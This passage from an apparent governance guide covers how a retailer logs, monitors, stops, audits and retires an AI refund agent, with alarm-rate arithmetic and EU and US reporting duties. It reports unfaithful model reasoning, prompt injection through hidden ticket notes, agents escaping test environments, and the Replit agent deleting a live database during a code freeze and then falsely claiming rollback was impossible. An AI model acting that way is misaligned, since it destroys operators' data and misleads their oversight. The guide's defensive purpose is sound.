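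A log of the model's written reasoning proves what the model wrote at that point, but not that the reasoning describes what caused the refund. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't tell from the text alone whether the reasoning describes the real cause.

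The model's stated reason is still worth keeping, because an investigator can check the facts in it. If the model wrote that a photo showed a broken lamp, but the log lists no photo among the data it read, the reason is false. If it wrote that a supervisor had confirmed the damage, the investigator knows to look for the source of that claim.

To find the cause, the retailer can repeat the decision. Suppose the agent paid for an undamaged table after reading a ticket with a hidden note. In the test copy, an engineer runs that ticket 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 18 times with the note and twice without, the note almost certainly caused the difference, whatever explanation the model generated. This works only if the retailer saved the exact input and versions and the supplier still offers that model.

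The policy decision in the record, by contrast, came from ordinary code that compared the order, customer and amount with stored values, so an auditor can repeat the comparison and get the same answer. A company that needs to justify refunds should rely on this part of the record.

### Customer data in the log

Saving the exact input means saving what customers write, including their addresses, complaints about injuries and sometimes passwords. The log becomes a second customer database, and engineers who have no access to the first may read it daily. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the log as well as the original records, and its data minimisation rule forbids using more personal data than a purpose requires. Mollie gives data minimisation as a reason for storing only necessary fields and keeping them for a short time.

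The retailer can reconcile this with a useful audit log by splitting the log in two. The long-lived part holds record numbers, amounts, decisions, versions and a hash of the text. The text goes into a separate store that few people can open, and the retailer deletes it after, say, 90 days. If a ticket is needed for longer because of a complaint or an investigation, someone can exempt it from deletion.

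This also lets a company erase one person's text without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the hash. The software should add a random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could confirm a guess about a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing the guess. The record numbers that remain may still count as personal data, so the long-lived part needs a time limit as well.

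Logs are harder to manage when one file mixes many people's data. Salesforce customers, for example, can't delete individual rows from an event log, so to erase one employee's activity, they have to delete the entire file, including everyone else's activity.

A log of the agent's work also records how many refunds Priya requests and how long each reviewer takes. The retailer should decide in advance who may use the log to judge staff, and in some countries it must inform or consult employees first.

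### How long the law requires logs to last

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which would include most hiring agents but not the refund agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it.

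These duties don't apply to hiring yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The National Law Review reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline, and moved the start date for uses such as employment to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same start date.

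An employer should compare the six-month period with its vendors' retention settings. Six months is at least 181 days, so a log that a vendor deletes after 180 days falls just short, and Zendesk's 90-day access log covers only about half the period. An employer that could have exported a vendor's log but didn't has a weak argument that the log was outside its control.

The AI RMF sets no retention period for the refund agent's logs, and Special Publication 800-53 leaves the period to the organisation. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The payment card standard, PCI DSS, requires systems within its scope to keep a year of logs, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. The refund agent is probably outside that scope. A sensible choice is to keep each refund's long-lived record for as long as its accounting record.

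### Three ways to watch an agent

A log helps explain what happened, but someone has to suspect a problem before starting an investigation. Monitoring checks the records as they arrive and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

Fixed rules are the simplest method. The retailer might raise an alarm when the agent refunds the same order twice or calls a tool outside its working hours. Staff can understand these rules and fix them quickly, but the rules catch only problems that somebody anticipated.

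Software can also compare the agent with its own normal behaviour. The refund agent usually makes four reads before a refund, so the software would flag a refund with no reads or a ticket on which the agent opens 60 records. This can catch faults that nobody predicted, but it also raises false alarms during a holiday sale, and a fault that was present from the start will look normal. Microsoft has extended a product for detecting risky employee behaviour to cover AI agents in its more expensive subscriptions.

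A second language model can check the records for problems that depend on meaning. For example, it might flag a reply that promised a customer free delivery for life, which a rule about amounts would miss. But the errors and hidden instructions that affect the agent can also affect this model, so it should have no tools and return only a score and a reason from a fixed list.

Whichever method it uses, the retailer should review sequences of calls as well as single calls. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that individually authorised steps can add up to a result nobody approved. For example, ten refunds of $90 might all be within the rules, but someone should look at them if they go to ten new accounts with the same delivery address.

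Monitoring also has to be fast. The refund agent's caps allow up to $20,000 an hour in wrong payments, so if the monitoring software had to wait three to six hours for a vendor's log, $60,000 to $120,000 could go out before the first alarm. Live monitoring should use the agent's own trace or the gateway.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one write in 1,000 is harmful, or about one a day at the retailer. A detector catches 90 percent of harmful writes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. That sounds accurate, but on an average day it produces:

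- real alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- false alarms: 999 × 0.02 = about 20

The share of alarms that are real is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20), or about 4 percent. Harmless writes are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than real ones. At three minutes an alarm, staff would spend about an hour a day checking them. They would soon start to dismiss alarms without reading them, much as reviewers do with approval requests.

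Catching every harmful write would raise the share of flagged writes that are harmful to only about 5 percent. Cutting false alarms from 2 percent to 0.2 percent of harmless writes would raise it to 31 percent. A buyer comparing detectors should therefore ask about the false alarm rate first.

The retailer can also change what the detector has to check. Assume four fifths of the harmful writes are refunds, and the rest are bad replies or other ticket changes. Blocking rules, such as refusing any refund above the original price, stop half of the harmful refunds. Another 120 of the day's 200 refunds exactly match a return the warehouse has scanned, so the retailer treats them as low-risk. For simplicity, assume none of the 120 is harmful.

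| Set-up | Writes checked | Harmful writes that happen | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful writes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every write | 1,000 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.10 |
| Detector on refunds only | 200 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.72 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Blocking rules, then detector on refunds | 200 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.36 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Blocking rules, then detector on higher-risk refunds | 80 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 18% | 0.24 |

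The blocking rules lower the share of alarms that are real from 15 to 8 percent, because they already stop some of the cases the detector would have caught. The rules are still an improvement, since they reduce harmful writes by 0.4 a day, so the retailer shouldn't judge its monitoring by the share of real alarms alone.

With the last set-up, staff get about two alarms a day instead of 21, but one harmful write goes unflagged about every four working days instead of every ten. Most of these unflagged writes are bad replies, so the business owner could add some replies to the daily sample of refunds.

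With only two alarms a day, the software can also hold each flagged refund until someone has looked at it. At 20 a day, mostly false, holding them all would delay a lot of honest customers. Alarms about low-risk writes can go into a daily list.

The 90 percent detection rate and 2 percent false alarm rate are assumptions, and the retailer has to measure its own rates. It can estimate the false alarm rate from a few ordinary days. To estimate the detection rate, it has to plant harmful records in the test copy and count how many the detector flags. If the detector flags 45 of 50, its true detection rate for that kind of harm is probably between 78 and 97 percent.

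Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance survey that found incidents at 47 percent of organisations also found that detecting and responding to them took hours or even days. The refund agent's alarms should go straight to the shift supervisor, who can stop the agent.

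## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and reporting incidents

By the time an alarm reaches the shift supervisor, the refund agent may have made hundreds of changes. Suppose an engineer edits the agent's standing instructions at 10:00, and it begins to refund whole orders when only one item arrived broken. At noon, a customer phones to ask why they got $180 back for a $60 lamp. At 125 writes an hour, the retailer has 250 writes to check, including 50 refunds, across about 125 tickets. If the agent's token stays valid for another hour after the supervisor acts, and nothing else blocks the agent, it can make 125 more. At three minutes per write, staff need 12.5 hours to check 250 writes and nearly 19 hours to check 375.

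### The order of work

1. Block writes. The supervisor sets the gateway to refuse every write from the agent. If the agent may be leaking data, the supervisor blocks its reads too.
2. Revoke tokens. The technical owner withdraws the agent's access and refresh tokens at all three vendors, along with any API key.
3. Stop queued jobs and sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.
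4. Preserve evidence. Someone copies the agent's trace, its instructions, its stored memory and the vendors' logs.
5. Find the affected records.
6. Reverse what staff can reverse.
7. Tell the people affected.
8. Fix the cause.
9. Restart in stages.

The first three steps should take minutes, because the damage grows until they are done. Evidence should be saved before the fix, because an engineer correcting the instructions may overwrite the only copy of the faulty version. Some legal deadlines start as soon as the company knows about a problem, so whoever handles privacy should hear about it on the first day, not at step 7.

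Staff should search for affected records from the last moment the agent was known to be working properly, because the first complaint may come much later. Here, according to the log, the instructions changed at 10:00, so every write after that is suspect. Staff can check the 50 refunds first, which takes two and a half hours, and skip any order that had only one item.

If an AI model helps with the search, its supplier's safeguards may stop it from processing hostile text from a ticket. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies in a self-assessment whether they could switch to a model they control if that happened during an incident. For 250 writes, the retailer could have people do the search instead.

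Before restarting the agent, the technical owner needs to issue new tokens and empty the queue. If the queue was only paused, the old refunds will go out when it resumes. The owner should also clear the agent's memory, because an instruction an attacker planted there would survive the repair. The agent then goes back through testing and a stage where it only proposes writes before it issues refunds again.

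### Why an off switch may not stop the agent

Switching off the agent's interface, such as its panel in the ticketing tool, stops people from giving it new work. But its credentials can remain valid, and any work already under way can continue.

| What keeps running | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid access token | Many services check a signed token themselves and never ask the issuer whether it is still good | A block at the gateway or in the payments tool until the token expires |
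| A refresh token | It can obtain new access tokens | Revocation at each vendor |
| Queued refunds | Another program has already accepted them | Cancelling them in the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | A timer starts them | Disabling the schedule |
| Other agents | They hold delegated access of their own | Revoking their tokens and blocking their refund calls |
| Other copies of the agent | The switch may cover only one | A block on the agent's identity as a whole |

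Blocking comes before revoking because the payments tool may still accept a token until it expires, even after the technical owner has revoked it at the server that issued it (see the first row). The agent could make 125 more writes with a one-hour token, or about ten with a five-minute token. If an attacker is using the agent, the extra hour could cost up to $20,000 under the retailer's caps.

A supervisor can't work all this out during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends preparing a list of the agent's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens beforehand, along with a decision tree for containment. The tree shows what the company can isolate without breaking its operations and what doing nothing would cost. For the refund agent, the tree is short. A supervisor who is unsure should stop the agent, because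 leaving it on could cost thousands of dollars an hour, while stopping it only leaves staff with about 62 tickets an hour.

The retailer should rehearse the stop with a $1 refund in the queue and another agent holding a delegated token. After the stop, someone should watch the payments log for at least one full token lifetime. If the $1 goes out, the stop procedure has a gap.

### What staff can undo

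| Action | Can staff undo it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong status on a ticket | Yes | Restore the old value |
| Deleted customer record | Yes, if a copy exists | Restore the record from the copy |
| Refund that was too large | Only by a second action | Ask the customer to repay the difference |
| Refund wrongly refused | Only by a second action | Pay it and apologise |
| Email to a customer | No | Send a correction |
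| Address disclosed to a stranger | No | Warn the customer, and ask the recipient to delete it |

Unlike restoring a value, correcting a mistake with a second action can fail if the other person can't or won't cooperate. The customer who received an extra $120 may have spent it or may refuse to return it. The retailer might reasonably let the customer keep the money, since the mistake was its own. It has much less excuse for not paying a customer it wrongly refused.

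Backups help with the first two rows only. Restoring the whole customer database to its state at 10:00 would erase two hours of legitimate work by staff. It also wouldn't recover any money, and the customer records might no longer match those in the payments tool. Repairing records one at a time is usually better, so the agent's software should save the old value before each change. A full backup is still necessary in case the agent deletes a lot of data at once. The agent's credentials must not give access to the backup, and someone should practise restoring from it. A SaaS vendor's own backups may be designed to restore its whole service after a disaster, so the retailer should ask whether it can recover a single record, and how quickly.

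Delay is the best protection for actions that nobody can undo. If the retailer's software held every refund for two hours before sending it to the payments tool, all 50 in the example would still be waiting at noon, and staff could cancel the wrong ones. With a 30-minute hold, they could cancel only about 12. Card refunds often take days to reach the customer anyway, so two more hours would make little difference. The software also has to hold the agent's reply to the customer, because otherwise the agent would announce refunds that staff then cancel.

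Deletion can work the same way. Many products move a deleted record to a recycle bin first. An agent that must delete records should have permission only to move them there, and a person should empty the bin later.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent deleting business data happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. According to his daily posts on the social network X, he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing, but on the ninth day it deleted the application's live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

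The agent's messages stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin later tried one, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. He also noted that Replit already had backups.

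The customer and the vendor agree that the deletion happened, so that fact is well supported. The cause is less certain because the agent's explanation that it had panicked is weak evidence.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had credentials that could delete the data. The retailer should therefore enforce a freeze with a block at the gateway. The false message about the rollback matters just as much, because a company that believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding data it could have restored. To find out what is recoverable, staff should check the vendor's documentation and run a trial restore, and never rely on the agent that caused the damage.

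### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing agent incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations during the preceding summer.

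NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially target models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", which extends them only to deployers of the same kind of agent. The refund agent finishes a ticket in about a minute, so the retailer probably falls outside even this wider audience and should treat the practices as a source of ideas.

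| Practice | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Mostly carries over: least privilege, a monitored gateway, a fast way to block the agent |
| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Carries over: severity levels, drills, an address where outsiders can report harm |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Carries over |
| 4. Validate and secure monitoring systems | Carries over: planted test records, and logs that the agent can't change |
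| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Carries over, as far as the vendors' logs allow |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Carries over, though a vendor may control the switch for an embedded agent |
| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Carries over |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Carries over: customers, banks and vendors |
| 9. Notify government | Mainly when a law or contract requires it |
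| 10. Share information publicly | Rarely needed, though the vendors should hear of faults in their tools |

Some details under the first practice don't apply to a retailer that rents its model from a supplier. For example, it can't stop anyone from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the agencies also recommend a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and software that carries out those responses automatically. The retailer could have its gateway block all writes after, say, three refunds in an hour that exceed the price of the item on the ticket, which might have stopped the agent in the example well before noon.

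The agencies also ask organisations to track near-misses, events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the payments tool blocks a $6,000 refund for a $60 lamp, the retailer loses nothing, but it should still find out why the agent requested it. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so the retailer has to set its own. One wrong $60 refund might need only a correction and a note in the incident file, while a repeated error or any disclosure of personal data would start all nine steps.

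Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That makes sense for restarts, but a pause can't wait for an executive. At the retailer, the shift supervisor should therefore pause the agent, and the business owner should decide when it resumes.

The practices cover only some of the retailer's likely incidents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, and their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. But they count an action as instructed if it came from the operator or from an attacker's prompt injection. The oversized refunds probably don't qualify, because they came from the retailer's own faulty instructions. A payment caused by a hidden note in a ticket doesn't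 qualify either, because the note is a prompt injection. The $60 payment to the wrong Martin was uninstructed, but one such payment is hardly significant.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which is also NIST work, separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. The hidden note would be an attack and the oversized refunds a malfunction. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks. Its existing incident guide, Special Publication 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). NIST plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but these focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, so the oversized refunds don't fit well in either project.

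The retailer's plan for an incident should start from the effect, which is that the agent has made changes it shouldn't have. Nobody knows the cause at noon, so the retailer should act without waiting to classify the incident.

### Help for organisations that someone else's agent harms

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident detection and response for cloud and SaaS systems, so his company could gain if potential victims felt they needed more help.

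Some of the practices take victims into account. The eighth is coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information. Notifying government and publishing reports could also help an organisation that doesn't yet know an agent has been in its systems. But all of these are voluntary steps for the agent's operator, so a victim can't insist on them, and a reporting channel is useful only to a victim who has worked out whose agent it was. Parnes's criticism is therefore fair as a description of who the practices serve.

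This criticism is weaker as a complaint about what the agencies should have written, because an intrusion by an agent is still an intrusion, and ordinary incident guidance already covers how to contain one. The new difficulty is that the operator may have the only full record of what its agent read and copied. Vercel had a similar problem after its break-in, because Context did not at first connect the token theft to the break-in.

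Companies can prepare for a breach by someone else's agent. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) warns that every organisation is at risk of attack by an AI agent, especially one with information or access that would help the agent reach its objective. SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The retailer could write a half-page plan that lists the security contact at each vendor and what to request: the times of access, the records the agent opened, any data or credentials it kept, and written confirmation once the operator has deleted them. The retailer should also publish an address for reports about its own agent, since a stranger who receives a customer's details by mistake has no other obvious way to report it.

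### Reporting duties

Most incident-reporting laws depend on what happened to data or services, and an agent's involvement makes little difference. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a breach includes accidental loss or disclosure of personal data. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, weekends included. It need not notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must still document what happened.

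| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection: tell the regulator | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU data protection: tell the people affected | A breach that probably puts them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| US state breach laws | Usually data such as social security or bank account numbers | Varies by state |
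| US securities rules | A listed company with a material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| EU AI Act | Deployers of high-risk systems that identify a serious incident | Immediately; for hiring, from 2 December 2027 |
| Contracts with banks, customers and insurers | As the contract provides | Often shorter than the legal deadline |

The oversized refunds probably trigger none of the legal reporting duties, because they disclosed no one's data and the sums are too small to matter to investors. But if an employer finds that its hiring agent has been rejecting candidates unlawfully, the AI Act will require the employer to inform the agent's provider first and then the authorities.

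Two more US reporting duties are pending. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was expected in September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but on 10 November it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The US government's list of critical sectors includes commercial facilities, so a large retailer should read the final text before assuming that it is exempt. Forthcoming rules will also require federal contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, 2026). Many defence contractors already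 have that deadline.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* that few companies have adapted their plans to AI incidents. He recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, *AI Incident Response* (2026), which treats the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers separately and covers communication with regulators. The retailer could start by adding one page that lists these deadlines and the name and phone number of the person who decides whether each applies.

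### Retiring an agent

The refund agent's register entry ends on 30 June 2027 unless its business owner renews it. Retirement takes many of the same steps as an emergency stop, with time to do them properly. The retailer first stops sending the agent new tickets and lets it finish or hand over the open ones. The technical owner then removes:

- its access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys, at the vendors as well as in the agent's own settings
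- its connections to the customer database, ticketing tool and payments tool
- its accounts, scheduled tasks and gateway rules
- any rule that lets it act for employees or lets other agents pass it work
- its stored memory, including notes about customers and any search index built from their tickets

A key deleted from the agent's settings still works at the vendor, so anyone with another copy could use it, much as attackers used Zscaler's old Drift token. After removal, the technical owner should therefore try each old credential and confirm that the service rejects it.

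An agent's memory is easier to overlook because it gives no access to anything. It may still contain addresses and complaints that the retailer no longer has a reason to keep. Copying it into a successor can also pass on old mistakes, such as a note that a certain customer never needs to send a photo. If the successor needs some of it, a person should choose what to transfer. Switching off an embedded agent may leave its memory with the vendor, so the retailer should ask the vendor in writing to delete it.

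The audit log stays until its own retention period ends, because a customer may dispute a June refund in September. The register entry also stays, marked as retired. It includes the date of the last credential test and the name of someone who can still answer questions about the agent's work.
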